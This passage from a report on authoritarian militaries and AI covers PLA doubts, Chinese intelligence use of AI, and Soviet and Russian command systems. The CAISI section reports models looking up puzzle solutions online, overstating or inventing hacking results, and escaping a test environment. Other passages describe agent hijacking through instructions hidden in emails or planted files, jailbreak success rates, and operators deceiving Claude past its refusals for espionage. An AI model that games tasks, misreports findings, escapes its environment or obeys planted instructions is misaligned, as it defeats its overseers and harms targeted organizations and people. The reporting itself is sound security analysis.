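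Running too few trials is a serious fault when testing a system that must rarely fail. Suppose a team runs a targeting model through 30 simulated battles and sees no improper target assignment. If the model fails in a share *p* of battles, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches almost 10%. The team therefore cannot be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about one battle in eleven. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 clean runs. A supplier with a three-month deadline might manage that in a simulator, but the result would be of little use unless the simulator resembled a real war.

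Supporters of wide deployment propose three safeguards. "Federated verification" presumably means that several separate bodies check a model, watermarks help investigators trace copied or leaked material, and multifactor authentication makes users prove their identity in more than one way. These measures address concerns in the same literature about leaks and enemy tampering, but they would do little about over-aggressive target assignments, because a verified model used by the right officer could still propose the wrong target. Institutions that support DeepSeek also want oversight that preserves human authority, which would help if the officer had time to examine each proposal.

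### What Chinese experts doubt

These complaints continue a longer Chinese debate. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

Many of the writers did not trust the AI of the time. They worried that officers could not tell why a system recommended something, that people might be unable to control it fully, and that small changes to its input could fool it. They thought these faults could lead to attacks on civilians and friendly forces, and to wars that start or escalate by mistake. One article warned against using AI that nobody can explain in nuclear command or early warning. Bresnick notes that the Pentagon largely shares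 these concerns.

They also criticized the PLA's data and testing. Some military records were still on paper. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, and tests can be expensive and dangerous. Several writers wanted common standards, dedicated test sites and two-stage testing, in which engineers would test a drone alone and then with its swarm.

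All of this came before DeepSeek's rise, but the later evidence is similar. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found that the PLA expects great advantages from AI but acknowledges malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, covered more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. PLA writers still complained of scarce data and worried about backdoors, models that state falsehoods confidently, and "information cocoons," in which an officer sees only what the software selects. Some feared that AI would make errors so unlike human ones that users would overlook them.

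Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI or escalation in this literature. The two reviews selected their material differently, so this doesn't show that the PLA has stopped worrying about these risks since Bresnick's articles appeared. Bresnick's search terms paired AI with "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability," so they were bound to find articles about escalation. The RAND review drew largely on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which mostly cover how to make weapons work. Its researchers add that the PLA may discuss sensitive risks in classified journals or leave them to civilian specialists.

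They also found no article specifically about making military AI "politically reliable." One possible explanation they offer is that the PLA assumes its models already meet the party's requirements. If so, it may be mistaking acceptable political answers for loyalty. Developers do train models to give such answers under the civilian rules, but a model that praises the party in every answer could still obey a disloyal general.

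The Chinese military's AI models may so far have had few chances to disobey in important matters. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, and many articles about its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up combat decisions or make several machines work together.

### What outside testers found

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing institute, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average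 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over passwords.

CAISI also tested *jailbreaking*, in which the user tricks a model into doing something its developer forbade. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. For a PLA officer, this result means nearly the opposite of the hijacking result, though the press often treats both as one story about weak security. A model that is easy to jailbreak does what he asks despite its developer's wishes, which is a problem for the developer and the public, whereas hijacking lets somebody else give the model orders. If an intelligence unit has a DeepSeek agent sort stolen documents, the owner of those documents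 could plant a file with instructions for the agent to send back a list of everything the unit has collected.

CAISI's next major test of an agent's security went better for a Chinese company. That is some reason to doubt that CAISI looked for faults in Chinese models, which one might suspect because the Commerce Secretary presented the earlier comparison as proof that "American AI dominates." For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, as a military unit could. They used 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. They found the most effective attack for each model, then used it on new cases. None of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

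The testers then used a program that kept writing new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is closer to what a military agent would face, since a capable enemy would design its attacks for the model it expected. CAISI had found that an American model also did much worse against attacks made for it than against known ones. The figure of 12 times applies only to DeepSeek's 2025 models, because the best Chinese open model of June 2026 was much better, though still behind the closed American models.

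GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was framed. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose.

A model that resists hijacking can still be hard to control, because models sometimes reach a goal in a way their users did not intend. CAISI reviewed records of models working on 40 hacking puzzles and found that two OpenAI models had looked up published solutions online instead of solving the puzzles, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. None of the DeepSeek or Alibaba models tested did this, but the models made different numbers of attempts, and weaker agents may have been worse at searching. American models have also had failures comparable to Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August 2026.

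Political training could also cause problems. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models did, which matters most for intelligence analysis. The same training might also harm technical work. If a developer teaches a model to be evasive about certain subjects, a programmer who mentions Tibet while asking for a login page might get less secure code. A military buyer could check for this by making the same request many times with and without the sensitive word and comparing the number of security flaws in the results.

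### Choosing few limits and failing to impose them

A state may choose to put few limits on its AI, or the AI may break limits the state tried to impose. These cases can look the same from outside. If a DeepSeek model sends drones against a radar and they also destroy the village beside it, a foreign government watching by satellite cannot tell whether the commander's orders allowed that or the model disobeyed them.

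The requests for deepfakes, psychological attack and mass surveillance belong to the first case. They show that the Chinese state wants to use AI in ways many other governments would restrict, and nothing suggests that the PLA regards this as a problem to fix. The engineers' complaints about target assignments, the doubts about testing and the hijacked agents belong to the second case, in which the PLA wants a limit but is not sure it can impose one.

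Deterrence or negotiation may work on an adversary that wants few limits on its AI, while sharing safety methods, as Washington once did with the idea of warhead locks, helps only one that cannot impose the limits it wants. American officials who fear losing an advantage usually have the first kind of adversary in mind. Much of the technical evidence is about the second kind, which they have less reason to envy, because a commander who expects his software to pick the wrong targets will either use it less or slow it down by having people check its choices.

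Leaders who accept the risk could still field a drone swarm a year early and hope that its errors mostly harm the enemy. The experts' writings suggest that many Chinese specialists would advise against this, but the leaders who command the PLA could overrule them.

### Secrecy and accidents

A common argument is that authoritarian governments have more accidents because they are secretive. An officer whose drone nearly hits a friendly ship has reason to hide it, just as officers who fear the purges have reason to exaggerate their readiness. If he does report it, his superiors may classify the incident, so that other units with the same software never hear of the fault. No independent newspaper or legislature can force an inquiry. The usual example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Soviet secrecy had kept reactor operators from learning about earlier trouble with the same type of reactor.

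The literature on Chinese military AI gives this argument some support. Bresnick notes that openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so he treated recommendations for improvement as evidence that the writers saw a weakness. He also warns that self-censorship may shape what experts write and that the state may remove whole publications. Wang and colleagues suspect that Chinese news media leave out weaknesses the party would find inconvenient. An engineer who learns about other units' failures only from such sources would have a poor idea of how often the software fails.

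Defenders of the Chinese system could reply that the PLA can hide failures from foreigners and still share them with its own engineers. It could keep a classified record of every incident and make each supplier read it. Chinese experts can evidently criticize military technology in some detail, since they published the complaints about poor data, weak testing and V3's choice of targets. A leadership that fears losing control could also order every unit to stop using a faulty model the same day, without worrying about a lawsuit from the company that made it.

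Democracies also keep flaws in their technology secret. Boeing's manual for 737 MAX pilots did not mention the flight-control software that played a part in two fatal crashes, although regulators, courts and newspapers eventually exposed the fault. Armed forces everywhere classify the weaknesses of their weapons, so the difference in openness between China and the United States is smaller for military AI than for civilian AI.

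Secrecy is a better explanation for why a system would keep failing than for why it would fail the first time. Even in a secretive state, engineers can test a new model honestly if their superiors want to know the result. Once the model is in service, its faults show up in many scattered units, and fixing them depends on people who may lose their jobs for reporting them. The damage from secrecy should therefore grow as the PLA moves from prototypes to wide use. Outsiders cannot compare Chinese and American accident rates, because the PLA does not publish its failures, while American companies and test institutes publish many of theirs. A longer public list of American accidents is therefore not evidence that American AI is more dangerous.

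China's open-weight models reduce this secrecy. When a Chinese company publishes a model, foreign testers look for its faults and often publish what they find, so a PLA engineer can read CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 without asking Beijing for permission to run a test. He would learn which kinds of attack the public model resists and that attacks written specially for it are more dangerous. But he would not learn how the model behaves after his own unit has retrained it and connected it to weapons.

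## Chinese intelligence, hacking and influence operations

Chinese spies and hackers already use AI against real targets, and some of their victims and suppliers have detected it. By contrast, few outsiders have seen the AI described in PLA journals and purchase notices in use. AI is also likely to face the fewest limits in covert work, because a service that breaks into a foreign ministry's email has already decided to ignore that country's laws, and its government can deny involvement.

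### Spies, soldiers and contractors

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) seeks political and commercial secrets, and its provincial and city bureaus do much of the work. The PLA seeks information its commanders would need in a war, such as the position of an enemy fleet or a weakness in its radar. The Joint Staff Department has an intelligence bureau for this, and the Cyberspace Force breaks into networks. The police also spy on dissidents, including some abroad.

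China's intelligence and security agencies all hire private companies, which cannot easily refuse. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of one such company, i-Soon, with hacking for the Ministry of State Security and the police. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on request and sometimes on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to dozens of security bureaus. When a contractor acts on its own initiative, no official has to approve the attack beforehand, and the state sets limits only through what it is willing to buy afterward.

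Contractors also make it hard to tell who gave an order. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Chinese users in its surveillance cases apparently included a city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. Anthropic judged two other operators to be contractors, with low confidence in one case and medium confidence in the other.

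### The Claude campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, in a statement Schneier quotes in *AI as Cyberattacker*. Anthropic's report doesn't name an agency or present the evidence for this attribution, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

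By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People kept a few decisions for themselves:

| Stage | What Claude did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weak points | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Prepared and tested an attack, then carried it out | Whether to go ahead |
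| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Nothing |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. At that rate, one person could supervise several break-ins at once.

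Claude was unreliable at hacking. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator can test a password by trying it, but one with only ten minutes would struggle to notice an invented detail in a summary of thousands of stolen files.

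Anthropic forbids this use of Claude and had trained the model to refuse it, so the operators deceived the model about what it was doing. They let it take actions that Anthropic prohibits but still required human approval at the points that mattered to them. That approval was meant to protect the operation, since an operator who approves each attack can avoid alerting a victim too early or wasting effort on a false lead. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anybody asked whether a chemical company was a legitimate target. Such spying is not unique to China. The NSA also uses AI to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

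The group relied on an American product, so its developer, Anthropic, could watch it work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The group could have avoided the monitoring and the bans by running a Chinese model on its own servers, but in 2025 the best Chinese models were probably too far behind to be an attractive substitute. They are much closer now, so Chinese services have less reason to use American models that expose their work. If they switch, outsiders will lose one of their best sources of evidence about how those services use AI.

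### Later cases from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes the best-documented later hacking case. A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations, including several government agencies. They took students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. One set of AI agents searched network equipment continuously and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

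Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say the state was behind it. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The public material they collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. But they aimed all their hands-on break-ins at victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, or students hoping to sell what they found.

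The operators supervised their AI least where mistakes had minor consequences. Thirteen agents ran unattended on a schedule, downloading material from American military and government websites and other public sources, while the operators took a direct part in break-ins. Across its cases, which involve many countries and ordinary criminals, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

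Chinese security offices also used Claude for surveillance. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using Claude to prepare daily reports about dissidents abroad, and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. In another case, it first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but then produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control."

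The refusals in these cases came from the American model, and there is no sign that any Chinese official said no. But Anthropic saw only what the users typed, so it probably would not have known if a superior had told them to leave something alone.

Hackers can also combine American and Chinese AI. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against government bodies in Thailand and Afghanistan and companies in Taiwan. The security researchers who found the campaign blamed Chinese hackers, but SC Media does not mention a state role.

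The most serious recent accusation, and the least settled, is that hackers tied to China used Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks, to enter several US government networks. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) attributes this suspicion to American officials, citing a New York Times story of December 4. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were quite confident that such hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyze public information. They thought it likely that the hackers had also used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

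Artex contains no AI model of its own. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that a Chinese engineer published the tool in July and withdrew it in October, denying any connection to the attacks. By then anyone could have downloaded a copy. One version, downloaded about 9,000 times, had a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. An intelligence officer who used that version could lose control of an operation to an outsider even if the AI behaved perfectly.

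### What GoLaxy planned and what it did

Influence operations try to shape what people believe while hiding who is behind the message. The most detailed evidence of a Chinese company using AI for this comes from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing firm. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed the documents in August 2025. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. GoLaxy appears to follow Beijing's security priorities, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly.

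GoLaxy publicly offers to gather data and analyze public sentiment. But in the documents, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, it claims its Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro," can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that the system uses AI models, including DeepSeek's, to create fake profiles, map social networks and quickly spread messages that suit Beijing.

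The evidence that GoLaxy acted on these plans is strongest for Hong Kong and Taiwan, which the Vanderbilt researchers say it has targeted with campaigns. *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* (DiMolfetta) reports that the company also built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Such profiles would help someone write persuasive messages to politicians, but they do not prove that anyone sent any. SC Media goes further and says that the files suggest covert operations aimed at American political debate. In an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the researchers write that GoLaxy is already carrying out AI-driven influence operations, which would be true even if its only campaigns were those aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

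A propaganda company also has good reason to exaggerate its reach and connections. Benson (2026), who helped uncover the documents, writes in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. GoLaxy's messages also may not have changed anyone's mind. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations, and most of their content drew little or no real engagement, though none of the operations were Chinese.

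The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy thought its customers would permit. The company evidently expected officials to buy covert manipulation of opinion, and the PLA's requests for deepfake equipment suggest it was right.

### Analysts, models and party ideology

Recorded Future's June 2025 study of PLA intelligence found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchase records of the Chinese military and defense industry, but only three likely involved intelligence work. These were requests for a service to collect and analyze internet data, a system to spot disease outbreaks, and tools for scientific and technical intelligence. Fifteen other projects may have involved intelligence work, but their records were too vague to confirm it.

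The patents describe more ambitious systems. A research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, proposed training a model on reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical data and public sources. The model would help at every stage of intelligence work, from deciding what to collect to judging whether the results were accurate. Contractors sell simpler products. TRS, a data company, lists the PLA's National Defense University as a customer for its model for analyzing public information. Recorded Future did not check the technical claims and warns that sellers are likely to exaggerate.

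In February 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that if a command system relied on ChatGPT-like systems, their weaknesses in intelligence work could have catastrophic consequences. Other PLA researchers considered existing language models too prone to making things up to be used directly on public sources.

Party ideology could make AI intelligence analysis worse. Pressure to conform reportedly already makes Chinese intelligence services less objective, and they tend to assume the worst about foreigners. Recorded Future expects a model trained on their reports to pick up the same bias. It also expects developers to favor ideologically safe models, because the PLA is more likely to adopt them. In a crisis, a biased model could encourage leaders to overreact.

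The PLA's own tests might miss this. Suppose a service has reports on 100 foreign naval exercises, and its analysts called 20 of them rehearsals for an attack when only two were. A model that perfectly learns the analysts' habits will match all 100 reports, so it will score perfectly when tested against the archive. But it will be wrong about 18 exercises, and officers may mistake its match with the analysts for independent confirmation.

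China's civilian AI rules would not stop an intelligence service from using a model without political filters. The service could retrain a Chinese model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the party censors. A political slant is harder to remove than a refusal, because a model may have learned it from thousands of ordinary-looking documents. The service could also start with a foreign model. PLA patent applications refer to Meta's Llama, several OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude, among others.

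There is no good public evidence on whether any Chinese service has stripped the political training from a Chinese model. The closest evidence is the Claude cases, which suggest that some services would not want to. The users in those cases told Claude, which has no party training, to take the party's side. One told it to adopt "China's standpoint" and call the Falun Gong religious movement an "evil cult." Another had it replace "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around "human rights violations."

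Vocabulary alone does limited harm, since an analyst can write "Taiwan authorities" and still count Taiwan's missiles correctly. These users were also writing for officials who expected such language, and a general planning a landing might prefer a blunter report. But if the bias comes from what superiors want to read, changing the model will not remove it. Some Chinese specialists instead see a model without party ideology as the danger. In June 2024, researchers at the national police university warned that ChatGPT's "Western capitalist values" could undermine the party's ideological leadership of intelligence work.

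### What holds a covert service back

Chinese security offices typed the names of their targets into an American company's product, even though secrecy should have discouraged them. One user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The PLA may be stricter, since its researchers mention the difficulty of using state secrets to train models. Secrecy therefore affects which model a service uses and what data the model sees, but does little to limit what the service orders the model to do.

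Fear of exposure has not stopped this kind of hacking either. Less than a year after Anthropic publicized the 2025 campaign, it reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same approach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also found hackers using AI more in the last quarter of 2025. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, so when it is exposed, it mostly loses some accounts, tools and access.

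*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because a lone criminal can now do work that once required a state. A state that uses a public tool such as Artex can plausibly blame somebody else. But AI agents leave records that can help investigators. In 2025 Claude wrote detailed notes on each stage of the campaign, and the servers behind the attacks on Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan contained the operators' own logs.

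Fear of escalation probably restrains sabotage much more than spying. Anthropic reported data theft in the 2025 campaign but did not report deliberate destruction. There is no public report of the Volt Typhoon hackers switching anything off, though they may be saving their access to power grids for the start of a war, when it would be most valuable. Either way, Chinese leaders have good reason to require human approval before an AI touches grid equipment, because the US might mistake an accidental blackout for the start of an attack.

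Political supervision protects the party first. An MSS officer who collected files on party leaders would be in great danger, but his superiors have little reason to object if he has an AI read a foreign minister's email. Supervision is also weak where contractors hack targets first and look for a buyer later. Leaders who wanted to limit AI hacking would have to find out which companies were doing it and with which tools. This would be easier if the MSS ran models on its own servers, where it could log every command and require approval before an AI agent entered a new network.

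## Russia: Soviet command traditions and autonomy in the Ukraine war

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so most public evidence about its AI comes from documents, tests of commercial models and exposed hacking. Russia inherited a nuclear command system that Soviet engineers had partly automated by the mid-1980s, and its army has flown drones against a capable enemy in Ukraine. If authoritarian great powers typically combine tight control at the top with few limits on use, Russia should show the same pattern.

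### Who held the warheads

Soviet leaders mostly settled the always/never problem in favor of "never." In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that the first Soviet bombs were so complicated that specialist crews had to assemble them from stored components. For about a decade the industry that made the weapons also kept them, and the armed forces would apparently have needed a joint decision by political and military leaders to get one. In 1958 custody passed to the Defense Ministry's new 12th Main Directorate, which was separate from the units that would fire the weapons. Ships later carried their own nuclear torpedoes and missiles, and from the late 1960s missile crews took custody of the warheads in their silos.

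Other accounts give the KGB, the Soviet security service, a larger role. FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces* cites unnamed Western sources for the claim that the KGB held and transported warheads until the late 1960s. Podvig doesn't mention KGB custody. He cites the 12th Main Directorate's published history, which is probably better evidence than the unnamed sources. The two versions may describe different jobs, since Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West in the early 1960s, reported that KGB troops guarded depots belonging to the Defense Ministry.

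The KGB watched the officers. Its special departments in the armed forces listened to soldiers' phone calls, read their letters, ran informers among them and protected nuclear secrets. The KGB also had a strategic communications network independent of the military's. The Soviet army also had political officers, but from 1942 they served under the commander, whereas a PLA political officer shares authority with the commander.

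This arrangement failed in August 1991, when the head of the KGB and the defense minister joined the same coup. The plotters cut the telephone lines to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and took the briefcase he could use to authorize a nuclear launch. He was without it for about three days, and on the first morning of the public takeover the plotters raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. The command system could pass some of the leader's powers to the military if he stopped communicating, in case an enemy had killed him, but it had no way to distinguish a dead president from a captive one. A military AI with orders to obey the defense minister whenever the president is unreachable would have the same weakness.

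Russia has kept much of the old custody system. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) describes how the 12th Main Directorate's troops hold nuclear bombs and air-launched cruise missiles at an airbase until they load them on an aircraft that is ready to take off.

### What Perimeter automated and what it left to people

Perimeter is a backup system for ordering a nuclear strike after an enemy has destroyed the normal chain of command. Many people know it as the Dead Hand and believe it can launch Russia's missiles by itself. The following table combines Podvig's account with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited. Both warn that public information about the system is limited.

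| Stage | What the machinery does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Keeps the launch system disconnected, so that it cannot carry out an order | Whether to raise readiness in a crisis |
| Warning | Satellites and radars report missiles and estimate the size of the attack | Whether the alarm is believable |
| Preliminary command | Connects the links that can carry a launch order | Whether to issue this command, which only the national leadership can do |
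| Loss of the leadership | Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, and equipment checks whether the leaders are still in contact | Whether to retaliate, which falls to officers in a surviving command post |
| Sending the order | Rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes | Nothing more |
| Launch | Missiles in silos can fire without their crews | Nothing more |

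Under Perimeter, officers in a surviving post can launch without the leader only if he has authorized this in advance, the sensors have detected nuclear explosions, and they have lost contact with the leadership. The system automates much of the detection and nearly everything after the decision to launch, but not the decision. Podvig adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post have.

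The designers considered automating the decision. In their original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first sign of an attack, and the rockets would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. A leader who was unsure about a warning could then have waited for better information, since his death would no longer prevent retaliation. The chapter reports that the designers rejected the plan because the countdown might be impossible to stop. Soviet engineers thus gave up some certainty of retaliation to keep the system controllable. They had also aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

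Some officials still wanted the automatic version. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry. He complained that nobody was paying enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system," which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. His complaint suggests that the Soviet Union did not have such a system at the time, since someone in his job would probably have known about it.

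Accounts of Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter, often blur whether a human makes the launch decision. A RAND study calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, a description that would also fit a system in which a surviving officer decides. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, citing Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, reports that it was not totally automatic. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* leaves the decision to a "lowly bunker officer." He would have been alone with his instruments and had no superior to ask, so human control would have been very weak.

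Automation also served the leaders in Moscow, as the theory of coup-proofing would suggest. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Soviets had designed a system that let top decision-makers bypass the entire chain of command and fire missiles by remote control. The leaders liked this because it kept control at the political center. Blair saw the danger that whoever held the codes could act irrationally and no officer further down would be able to object. But the Soviet system required more agreement at the top than the rules around Xi seem to. According to the 2001 chapter, a first strike required both the defense minister and the supreme commander to order staff to enter a false "missile attack" signal by hand, because the system would not otherwise release the launch codes.

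Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably still in place. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming missiles, before any of them explode. He thinks this may be a way to keep an attacker guessing. If Russian leaders came to rely on launching this way, any AI that interpreted radar and satellite data would matter much more, because no explosion would have confirmed its warning. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports that the armaments program for 2027 to 2036 provides for wide use of AI and lists strategic nuclear forces among its top priorities. Missile forces could use AI for maintenance or to guard bases without giving it a part in launch decisions.

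### A controlled program with a forbidden purpose

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Within about two years Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made vaccines and other medicines. Tens of thousands of people secretly worked there on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. The military set the requirements and the KGB handled secrecy. The program stayed secret for about 15 years, until one of Biopreparat's institute directors defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992.

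Biopreparat was under the Soviet leadership's control, and its scientists did the illegal work the leadership wanted. A foreign government that learned only how closely Moscow supervised the laboratories would have had no reason to feel safer.

Close supervision did not make the work safe either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The laboratory belonged to the Defense Ministry, not Biopreparat, but both operated under the same secrecy, which kept the truth from foreign governments and from the local doctors treating the victims.

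Belief in an unrestricted enemy also made it easier for the people who built Soviet biological weapons to continue, though Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was running a secret program of its own. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Alibek toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, found no sign of a current program and soon left Biopreparat.

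### What Russia means by human control

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so Russia can build them without breaking one. In 2022, its Defense Ministry adopted a concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Russia cited this document in a 2025 submission to the United Nations as evidence that it takes the law seriously, but without quoting the concept. That submission and a similar one from 2024 are better guides to Russia's position.

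Both papers call human control an important constraint and say an operator should be able to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off. But they allow an "upper-level control system" to do this instead, and that could be another machine. They leave the form of control to each state and accept "means other than direct control," such as more reliable equipment, limits on target types and on where and how long a weapon operates, tests in realistic conditions, and trained operators. By this standard, a drone that hunts for tanks in a given area for half an hour, with nobody watching, could count as under human control.

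That position has some merit, because limits on area, time and target are real restraints, and a minefield has fewer of them. But in both documents Russia rejects "meaningful human control," the phrase many other governments use for a stricter standard, saying it has no general relation to law. In 2025 it also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as legal concepts, although its own list of ways to exercise control begins with greater reliability. It opposes new bans and considers even talks about rules of behavior premature.

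The definition of autonomous weapons that Russia proposed in 2024 would leave little to regulate. It covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems, "other than ordnance," that work without any involvement of an operator. Attack drones that destroy themselves on impact are a kind of munition, so Russia could argue that the definition excludes them however autonomous they become. The definition would also exclude a drone whose operator only picks the search area, because that counts as involvement.

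Russia also argues in its submissions that autonomous weapons can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes." Fatigue and panic cause errors, and some soldiers' attitudes lead them to kill people they should spare. But Russia treats a soldier's conscience here only as a source of error, when it can also stop an unlawful attack.

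Russia clearly assigns responsibility to the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use, a rule that would be useful if military courts enforced it. It is also uncertain how much the Defense Ministry can shape what its troops use. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) cites the analyst Pavel Luzin, who thinks the ministry is unlikely to develop AI weapons effectively alone because the best graduates go elsewhere. Much of the work has moved to state-owned companies. Volunteer groups and small workshops also supply drones directly to Russian units, and a concept written in Moscow may have little influence on these suppliers.

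### How jamming rewards onboard targeting

The small attack drones that both armies use in huge numbers normally depend on two radio links, one that carries video to the pilot's goggles and one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer floods the drone's receiver with noise on the command frequencies, so it can no longer pick out the commands.

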